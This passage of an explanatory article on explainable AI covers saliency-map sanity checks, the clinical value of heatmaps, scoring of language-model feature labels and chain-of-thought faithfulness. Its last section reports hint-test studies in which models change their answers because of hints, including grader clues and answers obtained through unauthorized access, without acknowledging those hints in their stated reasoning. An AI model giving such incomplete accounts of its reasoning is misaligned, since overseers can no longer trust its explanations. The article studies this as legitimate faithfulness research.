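A heatmap from either method shows which pixels affect the model's score and which hardly do. It doesn't show whether disease is present in the hot region or what the model picked up there. Heat over a collarbone might reflect a fracture, a metal plate or the thin bone of an elderly patient, and whoever reads the map has to guess which.

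### Randomizing the model's weights

Some methods produce a sharp, convincing outline of the ribs and lungs for almost any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for such methods. Researchers replace the network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, with random numbers, which erases everything it has learned about X-rays. If a method still produces the same heatmap, it cannot be explaining what the trained model learned.

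The paper illustrates this with a model that has two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights. If the trained weights are 3 and 1, for example, the first input's value on the heatmap is three times the second's. If random values of 0.5 and 2 replace those weights, the second input's value becomes four times the first's. A program that traces the edges in the picture doesn't use the weights, so it would draw the same map both times.

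Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of a real network. They reset all the weights, either at once or cumulatively from layer to layer, and in separate tests reset a single layer while leaving the rest unchanged. After each reset, they made a new map and compared it with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels keep the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A companion test uses a second model trained on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a scan of healthy lungs may be labeled "pneumonia". The second model's maps should also differ from those of the model trained on the correct labels.

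One of the methods that failed the test was guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they travel back through the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that the failing methods had done very well on other metrics. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 re-run of the test, found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

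The re-run also gave a reason to be cautious when a method passes the test. For one gradient method, the rank correlation dropped almost to zero as soon as the researchers randomized the last layer, and stayed there while they randomized the rest. A score that falls that low at the first step can't separate a good method from a mediocre one. The researchers also suggest that random weights make the network's response less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map may be noise rather than evidence that the original map was right.

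*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the failures reported in the original test. Its images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers knew which object a correct map should highlight. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. The plain gradient method also passed, and the researchers saw no reason to prefer either method based on the test. The result of the original test therefore depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, and their maps will look alike even if the method works. Chest X-rays could easily cause the same problem, since they all have much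 the same layout.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a more interpretable image classifier, randomized its network layer by layer, found that the new maps correlated poorly with the originals, and concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator, then coloured the scan with the output, would explain nothing, but it would pass because its maps would change completely with every reset. Passing rules out one serious fault, that a method's maps don't depend on the weights, but a radiologist can't use the result to judge the map on her screen.

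### Comparing a map with a radiologist's markings

In the other common test, evaluators compare the hot region with the region a radiologist has marked. Saporta and colleagues (2022) made this a standard exercise with CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined each finding. Of the seven methods they tried, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven did worse than a human benchmark. Later papers, such as *MedicalPatchNet*, use the same collection and report two plausibility metrics, hit rate and intersection over union. Hit rate is the share of scans on which the hottest point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them.

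Suppose an X-ray is divided into 400 squares and a radiologist outlines pneumonia in 20 of them. A heatmap has no sharp edge, so the evaluator has to choose how hot a square must be to count as highlighted.

| Region compared with the radiologist's 20 squares | Squares in the region | Squares in both | Squares in either | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, strict cut-off | 25 | 15 | 30 | 0.50 |
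| Heatmap, loose cut-off | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Template of where pneumonia usually appears | 24 | 16 | 28 | 0.57 |

The loose cut-off covers the radiologist's whole region but scores lower because it also covers 40 squares outside it. The template scores highest, so an overlap of 0.50 here is worse than an informed guess by someone who used only the records of earlier patients and never saw this scan or the model.

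*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps", 2026), a Russian news report, describes an audit by researchers at IIIT Hyderabad in India that found this pattern in real models. The researchers studied attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each part of an image in its calculations. They compared maps from four models with radiologists' markings on three public data sets and an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung. The maps from MAIRA-2, a model specialized for chest X-rays, overlapped most with the markings, followed by those from MedGemma, Google's medical model. But on typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than templates made from average anatomy. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma beat the templates only when the finding was somewhere unusual.

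*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used a different control. It measured how far attention maps overlapped the boxes radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays, then shifted the boxes or placed them at random and measured again. The maps never overlapped the true boxes more than the moved ones. On 643 further images, no method put more than 22 percent of its heat inside the radiologist's outline. That figure also needs a control, because 22 percent would be well above chance if the outline covered 5 percent of the image but below chance if it covered 30 percent. The result is worse than the one from Hyderabad, even though both audits included MedGemma. One possible reason is that averaging over mostly typical cases hides good performance on unusual ones.

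High overlap would not prove that a model used the marked region, either. The template in the example overlaps well and has no connection to any model. Finding out what a model used requires changing the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid patches and recorded which ones altered the answer. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer from the text of the question alone in 99.1 percent of cases. It barely used the X-ray, so hiding patches had almost no effect. Its attention maps still correlated with the results of hiding patches, but both signals were close to zero. A radiologist who saw heat over the correct lung would reasonably assume that the X-ray had influenced the answer.

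High overlap also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right. A white area at the base of a lung may be pneumonia, fluid or collapsed tissue. A model that relies on exactly that area but mistakes fluid for pneumonia gets a perfect overlap score with a wrong diagnosis. A model can also answer correctly when its map is poorly focused on the relevant area. In one case in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, a paper from May 2026, four models all correctly answered a question about metal hardware near a patient's left shoulder, but their maps differed. Those of the two medically trained models were concentrated on the hardware, while those of the two general-purpose models were spread over much less specific areas.

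Human review doesn't settle which heatmaps are best, because reviewers and automatic metrics can disagree. In the Hyderabad audit, radiologists reviewed 124 cases and judged the maps differently from the automatic metric, sometimes finding a broad region that made clinical sense more convincing than a tight match. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a similar conflict. The researchers revealed chest X-rays bit by bit, using each heatmap to choose the order, and measured how well the model's score recovered. A random order got 0.683. Guided integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, got 0.735. Grad-CAM got 0.594, below the random order, even though the researchers had found its maps more focused and easier to interpret. They concluded that the metric should be used cautiously. They may be right, but Grad-CAM's low score could also be correct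 if its maps looked good without showing what the model relied on.

### A biased model shown to 457 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

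The clinicians judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's ratings for the three diagnoses. A standard model rated three of the six cases, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased rated the other three. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the ratings with or without image explanations. Michigan Engineering shows a heatmap from a standard case that highlights clinically relevant parts of the lung in a patient with pneumonia. In biased cases, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

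Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73 percent. It rose by 4.4 percentage points, to about 77 percent, when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. Because they saw both together, the gain can't be credited to the heatmaps. With the biased model's predictions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, to about 62 percent, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

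The heatmaps showed evidence of the bias. A developer who saw heat on the bones of one elderly patient after another would suspect a fault and could test for it. The clinicians each saw three biased predictions, mixed with three ordinary ones. To recover from the model's error, a clinician had to notice that the heat was in the wrong place, work out that the model was using a sign of old age, decide to disregard the rating, and then make the diagnosis unaided. A faithful explanation can help with the first of these four steps and perhaps the second.

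### Annotations on brain scans

A trial reported in October 2026 had a more encouraging result. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It is almost certainly the same experiment described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), since the design and sample match. In that experiment, 125 people looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Fifty were radiologists, and the other 75 were doctors from other specialties and medical trainees.

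Each participant read all 50 cases three times, in separate sessions: once without AI, once with an AI prediction alone, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases. The participants' more damaging mistake was rejecting correct advice, which they tended to do when uncertain. Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

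People will probably quote the trial's odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.49 to 2.28. A reader who is right 75 percent of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.84 gives about 5.5 to 1, or roughly 85 percent. But according to Yesil, the ratio compares correct, annotated advice with no AI. It includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong, so it can't show how much the annotations added or how they affected error recovery. The trial's design may also partly explain the finding that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. The AI made four correct predictions for every wrong one, so participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice.

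With correct annotated advice, readers took 1.8 seconds less per scan than without AI, a difference small enough to be chance. They were also more confident. Readers, especially the less experienced ones, rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain predictions.

### Why the clinical results differ

Readers could check the AI much more easily in the head scan study than in the X-ray study. An annotation on a head scan marks a place where there is supposed to be blood, and a doctor can look there and decide whether she sees any without knowing how the model works. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted bone in patients whose lungs or hearts were the problem. Clinicians couldn't tell from the X-ray whether the model had used that region, and they had to reason about the model when they had been asked about the patient. This difference probably matters more than the quality of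 the graphics. It would also explain why annotations helped most on scans with bleeding, since a clear scan has no blood to mark.

Even a heatmap that doctors can check against the scan adds little if the model's prediction has already given them most of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right on 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with its prediction, and 88.5 percent when the researchers added a heatmap made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the scan. The last increase, about seven more correct answers in 875 readings, was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the surgeons always saw the heatmap last.

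Expertise also seems to matter, though the evidence is less clear. An earlier X-ray study by Gaube's group, which AuntMinnieEurope covered in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, found that annotated advice helped doctors from other specialties more than it helped radiologists, possibly because radiologists would have found the marked spot anyway. But the doctors with the most to gain from a mark are also less able to tell when it is wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that MIT researchers found the benefits and risks of explanations for skin diagnosis both varied with the user's expertise.

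People in the same profession can differ too. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from scans. Each of the model's estimates came with an explanation that compared the scan with typical examples. Clinicians were more confident with the explanations, but some performed worse with them than without. Averaging the results would have hidden this, and a survey would not have shown it. In one survey covered by the systematic review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not measure whether the explanations improved diagnosis. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered (15.7 percent) to have a low risk of bias.

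Several trials of commercial tools cannot show how the marks on an image affect readers, because they did not test the marks separately from the prediction. Novak and colleagues (2026) tested a head-scan product that outlines the abnormalities it finds. Readers using it caught more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, and either effect could have come from the alert, the outline or both.

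The risk has a precedent in mammography, where computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots, did not live up to its promise. Most accounts attribute this to the technology. Pesapane and colleagues, who showed radiologists Grad-CAM heatmaps over mammograms, suspect that radiologists' behaviour was also partly responsible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Some may have relied too heavily on the marks, and others may have abandoned a correct first reading because of them. To find out whether its heatmaps have this effect, a hospital would have to show its radiologists the same predictions with and without the maps, include enough wrong predictions to measure the effect, and record how often the radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one.

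## Written labels for the internal parts of a neural network

A doctor reading a heatmap has to guess what the model detected in the hot region, so some researchers look for an answer inside the network. They choose one of its internal parts, collect the inputs that activate it, and ask a language model to describe in one sentence what they have in common. This sentence, or label, is a natural-language explanation of that part. It differs from a model's account of its own reasoning because the language model works from records of activity, usually another model's.

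The simplest part to label is a neuron, which produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, so one sentence rarely describes them well. Researchers now often label patterns of activity across many neurons instead. These patterns are called features, and a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to find them. The SAE converts the neurons' activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and each position in the list corresponds to one feature. "Feature" here means part of the network, rather than part of the input as in the loan and X-ray examples.

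### How a language model writes a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure that later papers have adapted. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active and gave them to an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The active tokens were marked and their activations listed, and the explainer had to summarize the pattern briefly. The procedure cost about $200 for a million features.

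The label depends on which passages the explainer sees. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activity led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from the whole range of activity led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. Accuracy in identifying active passages was 93 percent with the broader label and 74 percent with the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest passages led to the more accurate label, which was about food and reached 89 percent, while the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, with 54 percent.

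A reader could take a label such as "missed loan payments" to mean any of three things. It could mean that the feature is active on passages about missed loan payments and inactive on others. It could mean that the feature affects the model's output in a matching way, such as making the model more likely to write about debt. Or it could mean that the feature does nothing except represent missed loan payments. The most common scores test only whether the label predicts when the feature is active.

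### Predicting activations from the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. To score a label, GPT-4 read it alongside some test passages and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score, known as a simulation score, is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones p:

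score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages. In an invented example, a neuron's activations on "She missed two payments last year" are 0, 6, 0, 8, 0, 0. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 5, 0, 10, 0, 0, the score is 0.98. If it instead predicts no activity on "missed" and some on "year", giving 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 5, the score falls to 0.59. Doubling every prediction would not change either score.

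Most of the labels scored far lower than this. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of these neurons and found an average score of 0.160. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent of the total, scored at least 0.8.

A bad label could still get a high score because the researchers tested it on five passages on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. But if one passage in a hundred contains "2001", there is a 95 percent chance that none of the five random passages does, and the label can then get a perfect score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a real neuron that was active on "stop" after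 words such as "don't" and "can't", for which a label covering every "stop" scored highly. According to the paper, such failures become more severe as features become more specific.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8 on passages chosen to expose errors. The neurons were active on 64 percent of the passages that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels fitted 50 percent of the passages that activated the neurons (recall). Labels with higher simulation scores did no better on this test.

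### Asking a judge which passages activate the feature

Detection scoring replaces the predictions for each token with a yes-or-no decision about each passage. Another language model, the judge, reads the label and a few passages and decides which passages should activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that this method suits SAE features because they are inactive on nearly all text, so a good label mainly has to separate active passages from inactive ones. Detection scoring also costs less than a sixth as much as the cheapest form of simulation scoring.

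They tested each label on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range of activity, and 100 inactive ones. Median accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.51 with random labels. For labels of individual neurons in the same model, the median was at most 0.59. In a related test, fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. Median accuracy on fuzzing was 0.76.

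Researchers have since used "detection" for several different tests. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the judge must separate ten of the passages where the feature is most active from 15 random ones. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), all ten passages come from active features, and the judge must find the five that belong to the feature with the given label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 active passages, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 near misses, in which a similar feature is active but the one under test is not. Two models write the labels, and each judges the other's. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts fuzzing so that the judge predicts how active the feature is on each document, and the score is a rank correlation.

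### One label, several scores

In an invented example, a feature is active on 40 of 1,000 passages, all about missed loan payments, and its label is "late payments". A judge using the label picks out 50 passages, and the feature is active on 30 of them. The other 20 are about things like late rent and library fines. The judge misses ten passages that describe people behind on their loans without mentioning lateness.

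Precision is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, and recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. The judge also correctly rejects 940 of the 960 inactive passages, or 97.9 percent. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, its accuracy would be the average of 75 and 97.9, or about 86 percent. This looks much better than 60 percent precision because the test leaves out most of the false alarms. A test with all 40 active passages and 40 random inactive ones will, on average, include fewer than one of the 20 false alarms.

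The same label can get different scores depending on which passages are in the test. If the judge recognizes all ten of the passages on which the feature is most active, a test using those ten and ten random inactive passages gives an accuracy of about 99 percent. If the inactive half of the test instead consists of 40 passages about money owed for something other than a loan, including all 20 false alarms, the judge rejects only half of them and accuracy falls to 62.5 percent.

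The result also depends on how strictly the judge reads the label "late payments". The table adds two more invented judges using the same label on the same 1,000 passages. F1, which combines precision and recall, is twice the number of correct picks divided by the sum of the number of picks and the number of active passages.

| Judge's reading of the label | Passages picked | Correct picks | Precision | Recall | Accuracy with equal numbers | F1 |
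|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 24 | 96% | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Original | 50 | 30 | 60% | 75% | 86% | 67% |
| Generous | 100 | 38 | 38% | 95% | 94% | 54% |

The generous judge has the highest accuracy with equal numbers, and the strict judge has the highest F1. The right metric depends on the purpose, as with the faithfulness metrics for a refused loan. The 94 percent is not a reliable guide to how often the feature is active when a passage fits the label.

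Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this kind of fault. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on those of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet", but the broader label "animal" has perfect recall and the narrower label "dog" has perfect precision. A sound metric should therefore give a lower score when a correct label becomes too broad or too narrow. Only five metrics passed, including F1, intersection over union and correlation. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random passages, as Bills and colleagues had done. The area under the curve (AUC), a common detection score, also failed; for yes-or-no answers, it equals the accuracy with equal numbers in the table.

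Real judges differ less than the invented ones. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three judges, median detection accuracy was 0.74 with Llama 70B, 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.70 with the smaller Llama 8B. On simulation, Claude gave the highest score, 0.33, compared with 0.29 for Llama 70B, so which judge scores higher depends partly on the task.

The sample made a much larger difference in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), who labeled features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. When the researchers drew new active passages from the same collection, lasting differences between features accounted for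 only 18 percent of the variation in detection scores for Pythia and 7 percent for Apertus. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, even though the wording of the labels stayed similar. This may be partly because the features were about equally easy to label, which would make any ranking unstable. Rewording the labels had much less effect, so detection scores do seem to depend on what a label means.

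Some tests also contain clues that have nothing to do with the label. Chen studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for labels. Most active passages were 17 tokens long, with activity peaking at the ninth. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models acting as judges. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software because the website had not stored them. Chen found no sign that the judges used the clue, though few cases could have shown it, and did not find that the clue changed which features scored best. Still, a report that gives such a score for a label should also give the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

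A better check is to swap the labels between features. On passages without the position clue, one commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels, and at 0.013 when it used labels from other features. The labels therefore contain information about the features' activity.

### Changing the feature inside the model

A label can predict when a feature is active without showing that the model uses the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models that had random weights and had learned nothing. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words, so a label can correctly describe which words activate a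 feature that has no useful function.

Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by changing its activation and observing the result. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-2 XL. For a neuron with a label about years, they could run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They could then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

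They applied the same method to tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, changing between a small share and all of a layer's neurons. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activity directly tracked the relevant words worked far better than either method. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, and even the most effective small groups contained hundreds of neurons. The labels were a poor guide to what the neurons did, but part of the problem was that single neurons do very little by themselves.

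In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a later test on both neurons and SAE features in Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models. They held a feature's activation at a high level while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random, then asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the first feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

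Researchers compared ordinary labels, which an explainer writes from passages that activate a feature, with labels based on the feature's effects. For the second kind, the explainer sees which words become more likely when the researchers raise the feature's activation. Ordinary labels were usually better for predicting what activates a feature, while labels based on effects were better for predicting how it changes the output, often by a wide margin. Combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results.

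Paulo and colleagues also measured effects on output. Their score is based on how likely a judge thinks a label is after reading text from the altered model, compared with text from the unaltered one:

score = average of log p(label | altered text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

A large enough change can make any model repeat one word, which would be easy to describe, so the study compared only changes that shifted the model's predictions by the same amount. One feature had a detection score of only 0.6 but made the model write words associated with reputation. Across features, the score for how easily a feature's effects can be described had a slight negative relationship with the fuzzing score. A developer who discarded every feature with a low fuzzing score would therefore lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

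These tests give evidence of how a feature can affect the output. They don't prove that it has the same effect in ordinary use, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues held the feature at a high level on every token, which may never happen normally.

*FADE* (2025) gives each label four scores, which keeps the different kinds of evidence separate. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same scores and describes how to compute them. To score clarity, a language model writes text to fit the label, and the researchers check whether the feature is more active on it than on random text. Responsiveness and purity come from a judge's ratings of how well existing passages fit the label. These three scores concern the feature's activity. The fourth, faithfulness, comes from text that the model being studied writes while the researchers alter the feature, so the term has a narrower meaning here than in the rest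 of the field. A label that predicts activity well but the effect on output badly could still have a high average score.

### What a single sentence leaves out

None of these scores can establish that a label captures everything a feature does, because every test uses a limited set of passages and prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied one feature that was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that made the model more likely to write about war. The label "business competition" would score well on detection and "war" on a test of output, but a reader would need both labels to see that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

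Some newer methods divide the description into parts. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a label into separate conditions that can each activate a neuron, and *ADAG* (2026) uses one label for what activates a neuron and another for the words it promotes. These longer descriptions can still miss a rare use of the feature, and they are harder to read when there are millions of them.

### Labels as a search tool

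The best defence of imperfect labels is that they can help people decide where to look. Huang and colleagues, whose results were among the least favourable to labels, accept that labels can help researchers explore hypotheses. Van der Ben and colleagues also want to keep the method because it can cover millions of features, while tests that alter the model currently can't.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications, and a developer wants to know whether applicants' sex affects its decisions. She searches the labels of a million features for words such as "women" and "maternity", finds 200 matches, and alters each of those features to see whether the decisions change. If one of the 200 labels is wrong, she wastes a test. But if the search misses a relevant feature because its label is wrong, she never tests it, so sex may affect the decisions even if none of her tests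 shows it.

She can partly avoid this by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and recording which features change. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this would work better than searching labels, since measuring activity directly led them to far more influential neurons. But she can only do it for a problem she has already thought of. Labels are more useful for finding other problems, because she can read the labels of the features most active on mistaken refusals and may find a subject, such as the applicant's postcode, that she would not have thought to test.

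## A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is the model's natural-language explanation of its own answer, and to an operator it looks much like a colleague's working notes. If a lender asks such a model to assess an application, the chain of thought might list the applicant's income and three missed payments, compare the missed payments with her savings, and end with the conclusion that the lender should refuse her.

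### Why it may not be an explanation of the answer

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

A language model's stated reasoning can affect its answer, because the model writes one token at a time and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next token. A refusal notice written after a decision cannot affect that decision. But the model picks each token by a huge calculation, and nothing ensures that the text reflects the important parts of that calculation. The model may already be likely to refuse before it writes a word, in which case the text may only justify the refusal.

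*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes evidence of this from Mirtaheri and Belkin. They used probes, simple programs that analyze a model's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use a hint about the answer. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning.

### The hint test

No written record exists of what a model really did, so researchers test its chain of thought by adding an influence they know about. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer from the one it gave, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they assume the hint caused the switch and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

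faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions, and its answer changes on 80 of them when the hint is added. The model's reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 80 cases, so the rate is 25 percent. The other 120 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some of the 80 changes may be accidental, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If eight of them would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning didn't mention the hint in any of those eight, the rate for the rest is 20 out of 72, or 28 percent.

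The 25 percent describes the model under this test, and an operator can't tell from it whether the reasoning in front of her is faithful. Suppose the model assesses 1,000 loan applications, some of which include a note from a branch manager who favours refusal. The note changes the decision on 40 applications, and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them. If the reasoning never mentions a note that had no effect, 990 texts don't mention a note, and 30 of these (3 percent) omit one that changed the decision. If the note instead changes 400 decisions and the reasoning mentions it in 100, then 300 of the 900 remaining texts (one in three) omit a note that changed the decision. The faithfulness rate is 25 percent in both cases. To estimate how many of the texts she reads have such an omission, the operator would also need to know how often these notes change decisions, and even then she wouldn't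 know which texts to doubt.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added biasing features to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as an answer attributed to an authority, or sample questions whose answers appeared in a pattern of positions. The models changed their answers because of these features, but did not mention them in their reasoning. Those models came before today's reasoning models, which developers train specifically to write long chains of thought.

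In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether two models' stated reasoning included the hints that changed their answers. Young reports that the test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The hints were of six kinds: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given this answer before, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a clue to what the automatic grader would accept, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. Reasoning that left out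 the hint also tended to be longer, so length and thoroughness are not signs of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions from the same two sources. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, according to the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge in the study. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

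The reasoning acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. It acknowledged an answer from unauthorized access in 79.4 percent of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9 percent, and the model's own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent. A branch manager's note is closest to an expert's opinion, so a lender would be wrong to rely on the overall average.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways and found that the definition affects the result substantially. A search for telltale phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4 percent. Adding a vote by three language models on the remaining texts raised the rate to 82.6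 percent, while scoring by Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7 percent.

| Model | Phrase search and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most faithful model in the first column but not in the second. Much of the difference comes from texts that mention the hint without treating it as a reason. If the reasoning notes that a professor favours C and then argues for C on other grounds, the phrase search counts it as faithful, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. For hints about an expert's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5 percent of texts, when about 54 percent would be expected by chance, given their overall rates.

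Operators often see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter gives no reasons.

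### Unfaithful or incomplete

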